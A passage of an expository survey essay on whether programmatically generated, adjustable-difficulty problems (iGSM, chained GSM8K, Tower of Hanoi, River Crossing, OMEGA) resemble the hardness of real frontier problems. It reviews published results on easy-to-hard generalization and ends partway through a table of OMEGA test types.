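# Does artificially constructed difficulty resemble the hardness of real frontier problems?

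## Why difficulty is constructed, and how

In machine learning, *easy-to-hard generalization* is a model's performance on hard problems after training only on easier ones. Researchers often study it with a program that generates thousands of problems at adjustable levels of difficulty. They train a model on the low levels and test it on the high ones. This difficulty is constructed, because the researcher sets it by choosing the number of steps, the size of the instance or the amount of irrelevant material in the text. Natural hard problems are ones that people posed because they wanted the answer, or to test one another, and that turned out to be hard. The most extreme are frontier problems, which are at or past the limit of what experts can solve or check. Researchers disagree about how far success on constructed difficulty carries over to frontier problems. Direct tests are rarely possible,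 so predictions about frontier problems depend heavily on results from constructed ones.

### No answer key for the hardest problems

Most ways of training a language model need either worked examples or a judge who can tell good attempts from bad, and both get scarce as problems get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who hold a PhD or are studying for one get some graduate-level physics questions wrong as much as 40% of the time, even though those questions have objective answers. An open problem has no known answer to train on. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of problems with known solutions and a set of questions without them, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

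Anyone who invents a training method for that kind of question is stuck, because nobody can mark the model's answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk on how people might oversee AI systems whose work they cannot judge directly, Leike says a test task should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have a ground truth. But real tasks that people cannot evaluate generally have no accessible ground truth. He recommends planting a flaw in a real answer and seeing whether an evaluator finds it, an idea he credits to another workshop participant. An audience member objected that the evaluator might pick up traces of the tampering instead. That worry is fair, and it applies equally to generated problems, because their artificial part may have a signature that a model could learn.

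Researchers usually compromise by simulating the situation with problems whose answers they know. They split the problems into easy and hard, train the model on the answers to the easy ones only, and use the answers to the hard ones to mark its work at the end. "Hard" here means only harder than the training set, since the researchers already have all the answers. Some use questions that people have already sorted by difficulty, for instance by school year or mathematics competition level. Many others generate the problems.

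### What a generator offers

iGSM is a good example of a generator. Ye and colleagues, who introduced it in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), modelled it on GSM8K, a much-used set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems at grade-school level. Behind each problem is a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. The program writes one sentence for each quantity it chooses to state, puts the sentences in random order and adds a question. In an instance that Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, work through, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and so on through five operations to the number of organs in a salt marsh. One further sentence, about walruses in an estuary, has no bearing on the question. Because the program holds the whole network, it can compute the answer, write out a derivation with no superfluous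 step, and count the operations.

Generating problems by program has several advantages. The supply is practically unlimited. Ye and colleagues estimate that iGSM has more than 90 trillion distinct solution templates, before counting changes of number or wording. Answers are exact, and in iGSM a program can check the intermediate steps too. The experimenter can set the difficulty with a number. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is also less of a concern. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) argue in *REASONING GYM* that memorization is no longer a concern when no two instances are identical. That seems right for the answers, since a model trained on ten thousand mazes cannot recall the solution to a new one. But it seems too strong overall, because the model has still trained on the same kind of problem.

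With such a parameter, Puduppully and colleagues could train small language models on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations and then test them on problems a known number of operations longer. Natural problems could not be graded this precisely, one operation at a time. Accuracy was 98.8% at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23. The floor is about 15%, the score for always answering zero, because iGSM keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 23.

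### One problem, made harder in three ways

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about a boy picking kiwis that can illustrate all the usual methods of constructing difficulty. The version with a distractor comes from the paper. The other two versions apply methods from elsewhere in the literature, with invented numbers.

| Version | What the solver reads | Operations | Answer |
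|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice Friday's number. How many does he have? | 3 | 190 |
| Chained | The same, and then: he packs them in crates of 10 and sells each crate for $6. How much does he earn? | 5 | $114 |
| Enlarged | The original, with 4,417,352 kiwis on Friday in place of 44 | 3 | 13,252,114 |
| With a distractor | The original, plus the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were on the small side | 3 | 190 |

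Chaining adds operations and makes later ones depend on earlier ones, so a mistake in counting Saturday's kiwis also makes the earnings wrong. A problem's *horizon* is the number of dependent steps that must all be right. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) built a test set of chained pairs by using the answer to one GSM8K question in a second. If a model gets a share S₁ of the first questions right and S₂ of the second, it should get S₁ × S₂ of the pairs right, so 90% on each would give 81%. Most of the models they tested scored below this product, and the small, cheap ones fell furthest below it. The models overlooked details when the prompt contained a second question, and they made mistakes on the second question even after solving the first. Chaining can therefore make a problem harder than its two parts would suggest, even though each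 part is still school arithmetic.

Some variants add more difficulty than others. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthen a problem clause by clause. In their example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 under a two-step tariff, $24 with a third price band, and $18 with a further discount for large bills. *Scheherazade* (2024) describes chains of any length, including backward chains, in which each problem needs information from a later one.

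Enlarging the numbers in a problem makes the arithmetic longer but doesn't change the plan of the solution. The best-known set of this kind, GSM-Hard, comes from *PAL* (2022), which replaced one number in a GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Grading against exact answers can overstate how much difficulty this adds. In *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024), a model scored 70.3% on GSM8K but only 54.8% on GSM-Hard. Some substitutions had produced fractional or negative official answers for quantities where a sensible solver would round or drop the sign. Scoring the raw result of the model's calculation instead raised its score to 63.3%. More than half of the apparent extra difficulty therefore came from a marking convention, and part of the rest came from errors in the answer key.

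One can also make a problem larger, with twenty pickers instead of one or a month instead of a weekend. This adds operations too, so it overlaps with chaining. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) does this systematically by turning random computation graphs into school word problems of any chosen length.

A distractor leaves the correct calculation unchanged, but the solver must also decide which facts to use. In 2024 both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Shi, Chen and colleagues had already found large drops in accuracy from irrelevant sentences in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse as the number of distractors rose, on a hand-made set of 60 school problems. Those models are all a year or more behind the current ones, so the results tell us more about how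 distractors change a problem than about which ones mislead today's systems. Experimenters can vary distraction and length separately, as in the GSM-DC set from *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), which has one setting for the number of steps needed to reach the answer and another for the number of irrelevant quantities. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a language model to write the distractors, with instructions to produce a long, plausible document that keeps the correct answer the same.

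A child who can do the original kiwi problem knows every idea needed for the other three versions, but solving those also takes stamina, accuracy and some judgement about what to ignore.

### The answer comes first

A program has to mark the answers to these problems, so somebody must have told it how. For the kiwi problem, it just does the arithmetic. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 handwritten generators to give the program the same advantage on harder problems. For example, the program can run a sorting routine, while the language model has to sort the list by reasoning.

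The constraint is a little looser than it sounds, because a generator can start from the answer and work backwards. A program can make a Sudoku by filling in the whole grid and blanking out some cells, or set an integration problem by differentiating a function and using the result as the integrand. It can then mark answers by checking them against the rules or the original function, without solving anything. Some tasks are naturally much easier to check than to solve. Given a network of points and one-way connections, a program can quickly confirm that a proposed route visits every point exactly once, but finding such a route may take impossibly long. Zeng and colleagues think that such tasks could eventually let people train models on problems that people cannot easily solve. Still, someone had to understand the family of problems well enough to write the rules and the check. Sudoku and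 the route puzzle also have known solution methods, including at least exhaustive search.

Zeng and colleagues also designed each generator so that the easier problem is contained in the harder one. For example, anyone who can sort N+1 numbers can sort N by adding a number smaller than all the others, sorting the list, and dropping the first number. This gives "harder" an exact meaning, which natural problems lack. It also means that the kind of question stays the same at every level. But a larger instance may require a different method. Trying every possibility can work on small instances but takes too long on large ones, and Zeng and colleagues remark that finishing by hand in reasonable time often takes more sophisticated reasoning than brute force. Whether a solver needs a new method depends on the task and on the method used before.

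A frontier problem has no known answer or method. Nobody can say beforehand how many steps a solution will take or which facts will turn out to be distractors, so its difficulty can't be set by adjusting those parameters. Sometimes a program can check an attempt even though nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, as with a proof written in a formal language. Critics of constructed difficulty emphasize the missing method, because a generated problem seldom requires an idea that nobody has had.

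### How models train on these problems, and how researchers score them

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer trains an existing language model further on questions with worked solutions, so that it gets better at producing similar solutions. A person or program has to supply the worked solutions. The gains can be narrow. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, its score on ordinary GSM8K questions kept rising up to 400 training steps, but its score on chained pairs rose for about 100 steps and then fell.

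Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In prominent published recipes, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound, and a model can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. On the longest iGSM problems, Puduppully and colleagues found that 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid derivation, even though they had trained the models only on valid ones. Reinforcement learning also stalls when every attempt at a problem fails or every attempt succeeds, because there is no difference in reward to learn from. An adjustable difficulty parameter helps keep problems between these extremes. Zeng and colleagues raise the maximum difficulty whenever the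 model gets 90% of problems right at the current maximum.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@20 is about 88%. The gap shows how much the model can solve with luck but not yet reliably. Computing pass@k requires a way to check answers, so it can't be computed for frontier problems whose solutions nobody can check.

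### From prefix sums to generators by the hundred

*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced three collections that much of the current practice goes back to. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must report at each position whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. The strings run from 16 to 512 bits, and longer strings count as harder. The second collection consists of mazes. A program generates them at random with exactly one path from start to finish, and larger mazes count as harder.

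The third, chess puzzles, is the only one whose difficulty is measured from people's results instead of being set by a parameter. The positions come from real games on the website Lichess, where a chess engine picks out those with a single best move. A puzzle's rating rises when users fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which also used rated chess puzzles for an easy-to-hard experiment, warns that puzzles easy for humans can be hard for models, and vice versa.

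A companion paper, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), tested recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so can run longer on harder inputs. After training on 32-bit strings, networks running for about as long as in training got roughly 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right. With extra passes, they got above 90% on longer strings. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 ones, and over 70% with five more passes. Extra passes also helped networks trained on chess puzzles rated below 1,385 solve puzzles rated above that. The choice of tasks affects how these results can be interpreted. The researchers picked problems that programmers already solve with hand-written algorithms because they wanted to test whether a network could learn an algorithm, not whether it could find a method that nobody had.

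Later work identified sources of difficulty other than size. In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) had a model judge whether strings fit a given pattern and found several properties of the patterns that predicted failure, such as a need to track whether a count is odd or even. They then built a hard set from patterns with those properties. After training on that set, the model reached 90% accuracy on only 65.6% of the test patterns.

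Since then, researchers have built many more generators, and their main use has shifted from testing towards training. The Reasoning Gym library of Stojanovski and colleagues has over 100, covering algebra, logic, graphs and games. *Reasoning Core* (2026) gives each generator a single continuous difficulty setting, which controls proof depth, number of variables or plan length, depending on the task. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) sets the length of a logical proof and the number of candidate conclusions separately. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes both the generators and the programs that mark the answers. *DART* (2026) continues the older line of work, making a problem harder by enlarging it or by giving the solver less information to start from.

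### Three views and four questions

People who accept constructed difficulty as a stand-in for frontier difficulty tend to think that hard problems mostly require more of the same work, with longer chains of steps, more to keep track of and less room for error. Others think frontier problems are hard because they require an idea the solver doesn't yet have. One part of OMEGA, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, is meant to test for this with problems where the familiar method fails and the solver needs another. A third view is that the question is poorly framed because difficulty depends on the solver as well as the problem, so a ranking of problems by difficulty that holds for people or for last year's model may not hold for the next model.

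The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help answer. Does training on generated problems make a model better at natural hard ones? When researchers have compared constructed problems with real ones, did they find the same kind of difficulty? What made the recently solved frontier problems so hard? And does a model's success from one generated level to the next predict its success on natural hard problems? The value of the whole practice depends on this last question.

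## The case that hard problems demand more of the same work

One argument is that hard problems are hard largely because they are long. Any solution is a sequence of steps, and one false step can ruin it. If a lemma on page 40 of a proof is false, the proof fails, even if the idea on page 3 was brilliant. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) takes roughly this view. It names research-level mathematics, debugging and scientific discovery as work in which a model has to solve intermediate steps, carry the results forward and keep track of what matters, and it states that "any task of importance requires solving several challenging interdependent components".

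Reliability helps a solver find ideas as well as carry them out, so it matters even if the idea has to come first. A mathematician who thinks of an approach has to follow it through to see whether it works. A solver that botches half of its long calculations will reject about half of the good approaches it tries, and it won't know which ones they were. A reliable solver can also try more approaches. So someone can accept that frontier problems need new ideas and still expect practice on long chains of easy steps to help.

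### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting h steps right is then pʰ. The solver completes a task half the time when pʰ = 0.5, which means h = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999.

Those two solvers differ by 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, which most people would call negligible, but one gets ten times as far as the other on long problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. They apply the formula to a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks models complete half the time was doubling about every seven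 months. Each doubling requires a smaller improvement in accuracy per step than the last. Going from 69 steps to 138 requires an accuracy of about 99.5%, and the next doubling requires about 99.75%.

The assumption about repairs matters a lot because people who solve hard problems check their work. If a solver with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and it gets ten times as far. This doesn't weaken the case for long chains, because a model can also practise checking on generated problems.

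### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail on long tasks even when they have nothing to figure out. Their prompt includes a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a list of common five-letter words. In each turn they name one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and its plan from the words they name.

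All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right nearly every time. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A solver with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

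Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's exposure to its own mistakes, and separated them by rewriting the history. With a history of only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. When they planted wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and the more they planted, the further it fell. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the effect of length largely disappeared, but the effect of earlier mistakes remained. The planted mistakes did not affect versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering.

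Reasoning also lets a model do far more in one go. In another test, the researchers listed many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the pʰ model held, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These models are from 2025, so the numbers are out of date, but they show how widely models can differ in the number of steps they can do correctly in one go, even on a task that any of them can do one step at a time.

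This is good evidence that a model can fail on a long problem without lacking an idea, but it doesn't show that a model that can work accurately for long enough will have the idea when it needs one. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task "necessary, but not sufficient" for long real-world tasks, in which a solver has many possible actions and often several correct plans. They also point out a weakness in the test with long lists: a solver can add numbers in any order, or in separate batches, so a list of 2,176 words isn't a true chain of 2,176 dependent steps.

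### Training on chains of school problems

If length is a large part of difficulty, training on long chains of easy problems should help with problems that are hard in other ways. Motwani and colleagues tested this by chaining GSM8K questions, as Hosseini and colleagues had done with pairs. In their example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that answer. She has half the money and gets $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. James writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year. A program inserts each new number and recomputes the answer, so nobody has to write new solutions.

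They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training began with single questions and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps and 200 problems at each length. Each stage started from the best model from the previous stage. For comparison, they also trained with the same amount of compute on single questions alone, on chains of five alone, and on a random mixture of all lengths.

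The table shows the percentage of chains that the model solved. The prediction in the second column is the original model's accuracy on single questions raised to the power of the chain length.

| Questions in the chain | Predicted if errors were independent | Original model | Trained on single questions only | Trained on one to five in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79 | 82.79 | 86.80 | 85.97 |
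| 2 | 68.54 | 35.06 | 37.14 | 58.51 |
| 3 | 56.75 | 20.07 | 21.43 | 36.39 |
| 4 | 46.98 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 18.77 |
| 5 | 38.89 | 3.57 | 3.87 | 9.82 |

The original model solved pairs about half as often as it would if success on each question were independent, and chains of five less than a tenth as often. Hosseini and colleagues had found the same kind of gap with pairs. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by modeling the chance of getting step j right, after getting all earlier steps right, as p × σⱼ, where p is accuracy on a single question and σⱼ is the reliability with which the solver carries information to step j. From the table, σ₂ is about 0.51 for the original model, so after a correct first answer it was about half as likely to solve the next question as to solve a question on its own. The curriculum raised σ₂ to about 0.79.

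In one example from the paper, a chain of questions runs from duck eggs to dog walking, popsicles, root beer and squirt guns. The untrained model gets the first three answers right, ending with a bill of $20 for the popsicles and ice cream. The next question should start with 20 gallons of root beer, but the model divides 20 by 4 too early, starts again with 5 gallons, subtracts the guests from the gallons, and eventually answers −20 instead of 25. Each question is easy, but the model lacked a dependable way of keeping track of which number belonged where. Some of the gap may also arise because inserting a computed number can make a question more awkward than the original.

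The order of training mattered too. Training on chains of five alone left accuracy on those chains at 1.49%, and the random mixture cut accuracy on pairs to 12.66%. A model that solves 3.57% of long chains rarely earns a reward. In this experiment it made 16 attempts at each problem. If every chain were equally hard, all 16 would fail more than half the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their model, that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at the full length, but only linearly if the chains are lengthened gradually.

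The gains on chains look real. The researchers tested chains of six to eight questions, longer than any in training, and gave each model up to 128 attempts. The curriculum brought a lasting advantage over the original model, while ordinary training on single questions did not. Still, the final model solved only 9.82% of chains of five, though its accuracy on single questions would predict about 47%.

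### From school problems to competition problems

The more important result concerns problems that were not artificially constructed. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year over two papers. Motwani and colleagues ran each model 32 times on the 2024 and 2025 problems and averaged the scores. They also used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and one constructed benchmark, the version of GSM-Symbolic with two added clauses. All scores are percentages.

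| Training | GSM-Symbolic, two added clauses | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.08 | 64.20 | 1.77 | 5.10 |
| Ordinary GSM8K training | 47.60 | 66.20 | 2.71 | 6.88 |
| Chains of up to 2 | 50.80 | 67.00 | 1.25 | 7.19 |
| Chains of up to 3 | 49.48 | 66.80 | 1.67 | 5.73 |
| Chains of up to 4 | 51.92 | 68.40 | 2.60 | 10.00 |
| Chains of up to 5 | 52.00 | 69.20 | 3.02 | 10.52 |

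Motwani and colleagues emphasise that the AIME 2024 score doubled. The original model solved about 1.5 of the 30 problems in an average run and the final model about 3.2, a gain of less than two problems. Ordinary GSM8K training already reached about 2.1, so the chains account for roughly one more problem. On AIME 2025, the chains beat ordinary training by less than a tenth of a problem.

Those scores also changed unevenly during training. If practice at longer horizons were steadily building a skill that AIME requires, the score should rise with each stage. On AIME 2024 it rose, fell below the score from ordinary training after chains of three, and then jumped. On AIME 2025 it fell below the original model's score and passed the score from ordinary training only at the last stage. Averaging 32 runs reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but less than it might seem, because the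 researchers set the model to vary its answers very little. Averaging also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems.

The gain could also have other explanations. The limit on answer length in training rose from 768 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for single questions to 1,536 for the longest chains, so some of the improvement could come from a habit of writing longer solutions. That habit would help on AIME whether or not the model had got better at keeping track of results. Extra training might also explain part of the difference, because Motwani and colleagues label three comparison models in their table of chain accuracies as matched for computation, but do not label the ordinary GSM8K model in the AIME comparison this way.

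They offer one piece of evidence about the mechanism. They turned each AIME problem into a graph of operations, whose height is the longest chain of dependent operations and whose width is how much a solver has to hold in mind at once. The newly solved problems were taller and narrower on average than those the original model solved, with a height of 10.3 versus 6.75 and a width of 4.7 versus 8. That would be expected if training on sequential chains had helped with long sequential problems. But judging from the published averages, one group had about four problems and the other about three, so the pattern could easily be chance.

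Results on other models are weaker. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average AIME score rose from 2.09% to 3.18%, but training on single questions reached 2.87%. With the larger Qwen-2.5-7B and chains made from competition problems, the final model scored 64.88% on the harder version of GSM-Symbolic, slightly below the 64.96% from ordinary training. The largest gains outside mathematics were on other generated tasks, such as propositional logic, where the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but the score on generated geometry problems fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

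Motwani and colleagues have a strong result about chains and a suggestive one about competition problems. The MATH-500 result is probably better evidence of transfer than the doubled AIME score, because the test has 500 problems and scores on it rose fairly steadily. On MATH-500, the chains added three percentage points to what ordinary training achieved.

### Big puzzles and the endurance objection

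Critics of constructed difficulty suspect that large generated instances mostly measure endurance. The best-known results on the question come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), although the Apple study set out to show that reasoning models have a fundamental limit.

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need at least 1,023. In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks.

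The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models 25 attempts at each puzzle size, typically with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, models that don't reason before answering did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to zero, which happened at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they were well below the token limit.

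Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers read this as a weakness in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues read the failures as execution errors by models that already have the plan. Both readings imply that the models didn't fail because they lacked a method. This is a problem for using added disks to stand in for frontier difficulty, because the larger puzzle was hard for a reason other than a missing idea.

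The paper attracted replies within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing, made two main complaints. The first was that some models had stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi, saying that the pattern continues and that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though there were few trials. The second was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution.

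Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. In a revised version they dropped the impossible crossings and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they also reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move tends to come around move 40 of 255, far short of any output limit. Lawsen himself estimates that 64,000 tokens have room for about 12 disks. A decision to stop early would explain a short list of moves, but not an illegal move. The short program doesn't settle the matter either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model can write the program from memory without working out the method.

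Later reruns point the same way. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes the pressure of a long answer, but it still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated outputs in its tests on the same puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a case in which the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, kept going, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, though the solution takes 127 moves. More recent work has largely interpreted such failures as failures of execution. *LEAD* (2026) puts the optimal strategy in the prompt and compares models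 that work through the whole puzzle in one go with models that see only the current position and make one move. The disk counts above come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well get further.

These failures don't fit the simple pʰ model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If each move carried the same risk, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake came. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with randomness switched on and none with it off.

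River Crossing is a greater problem for the idea that a puzzle's difficulty is the number of moves it takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet it failed at a crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large crossings are rare on the web and that the model had seen few of them. Lawsen points to the number of choices at each move. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas other puzzles require search. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only crossings that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, across as many as 200 moves. It struggled most with much smaller puzzles, those with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

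The view that hard problems are long ones can accommodate this if the risk of error varies from step to step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a model of compounding errors in which three properties limit what can be learned: how fast solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows, how many actions are available at each step, and how local the effect of a move is. This account of difficulty is more believable than counting moves, but it gives up the convenient idea that a researcher could make a problem harder in the relevant way just by making it longer.

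### Sorting the relevant from the irrelevant

Long problems also give a solver more irrelevant detail to ignore. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated mistakes like subtracting the five small kiwis as a sign that models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. They drew a similar conclusion from problems with added clauses that do matter, where accuracy fell faster with each new clause. The pʰ model predicts the opposite, since with constant p each extra step lowers accuracy by slightly fewer percentage points than the one before. The accelerating drop might show a lack of formal reasoning, as they suggest, but it would also occur if a model's reliability at each step declined along the chain, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

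Distractors do more harm in longer problems. In GSM-DC, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* found that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with a larger exponent for problems that need more steps. The distractors led models to pick the wrong facts and to make more arithmetic mistakes. A few distractors may do little harm. In *BoardgameQA* (2023), a set of generated logic puzzles, the accuracy of models trained on the task dropped substantially only when there were many irrelevant facts and rules.

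Some of this is easy to fix. Shi and colleagues found that telling models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information consistently helped, including on questions about long passages that naturally contain irrelevant material. In GSM-DC, training on problems with difficult distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in training. If one sentence of advice improves a model's score, the test partly measures whether the model treats a question as one that may contain irrelevant information. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a pupil who subtracts the five small kiwis may be assuming that the teacher meant the number to be used.

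Irrelevant material still distracts newer reasoning models, at least on other tests. *Lost in the Noise* found that distractors closer in meaning to the question lower accuracy more and make models reason for longer. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models seem to mistake similar material for evidence and use it in their answers. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models that interpret images with versions of them trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned the distracting objects more often, and both kinds mentioned them much more in wrong answers than in right ones. More reasoning can evidently make distraction worse once a model has treated an irrelevant detail as evidence.

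Researchers constantly have to sort relevant from irrelevant information, and a model that can't do it in a kiwi problem is unlikely to manage in a laboratory. This is some support for using distractors as a stand-in for the difficulty of research. The distractors most like those in real research are probably the plausible, on-topic ones that *Lost in the Noise* found most harmful. But every generated problem includes all the relevant facts, so the solver only has to discard the rest. In research the fact that matters may be missing, and someone has to think of looking for it. The irrelevant sentences in a generated problem are also fixed in advance. The mould that spoiled one of Alexander Fleming's bacterial cultures in 1928 was a nuisance in an experiment about something else, and it became relevant only because he thought it might be.

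## The case that frontier problems need new ideas

One view is that a problem is hard when the solver's methods cannot solve it, and that more steps of a known method will not produce the one that is missing. Fleming's discovery of penicillin supports this view over the idea that hard problems mostly need more of the same work. He made the discovery because mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria, which greater care would have prevented. Mathematics has a similar example. For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Nobody could have proved this by drawing more circles, and Wantzel did it by translating the constructions into algebra.

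In the formula for long chains, a solver with zero chance of taking one of the steps has no chance of finishing, however reliable it is at the others. Practice on familiar steps doesn't raise that chance. But the argument depends on the chance being exactly zero. It might instead be one in a million, in which case the model could find the missing step with enough attempts or the right training.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

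The most direct attempt to test for missing ideas with generated problems borrows from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Someone can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as poets do with images. They can also explore an existing style of thinking, finding something new within its rules. Or they can change the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before, as geometers did when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

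*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns these into tests of what a model can do beyond the problems it trained on. Its 40 generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic, and produce problems that need about as much knowledge as AIME. Each test pairs training problems with test problems that differ in one of three ways.

| Type | Training problems | Test problem |
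|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a known method on larger instances | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two known methods together | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
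| Transformative: a different method | Count the distinct five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the distinct n-letter words that n − 1 each of a, b and c can make |

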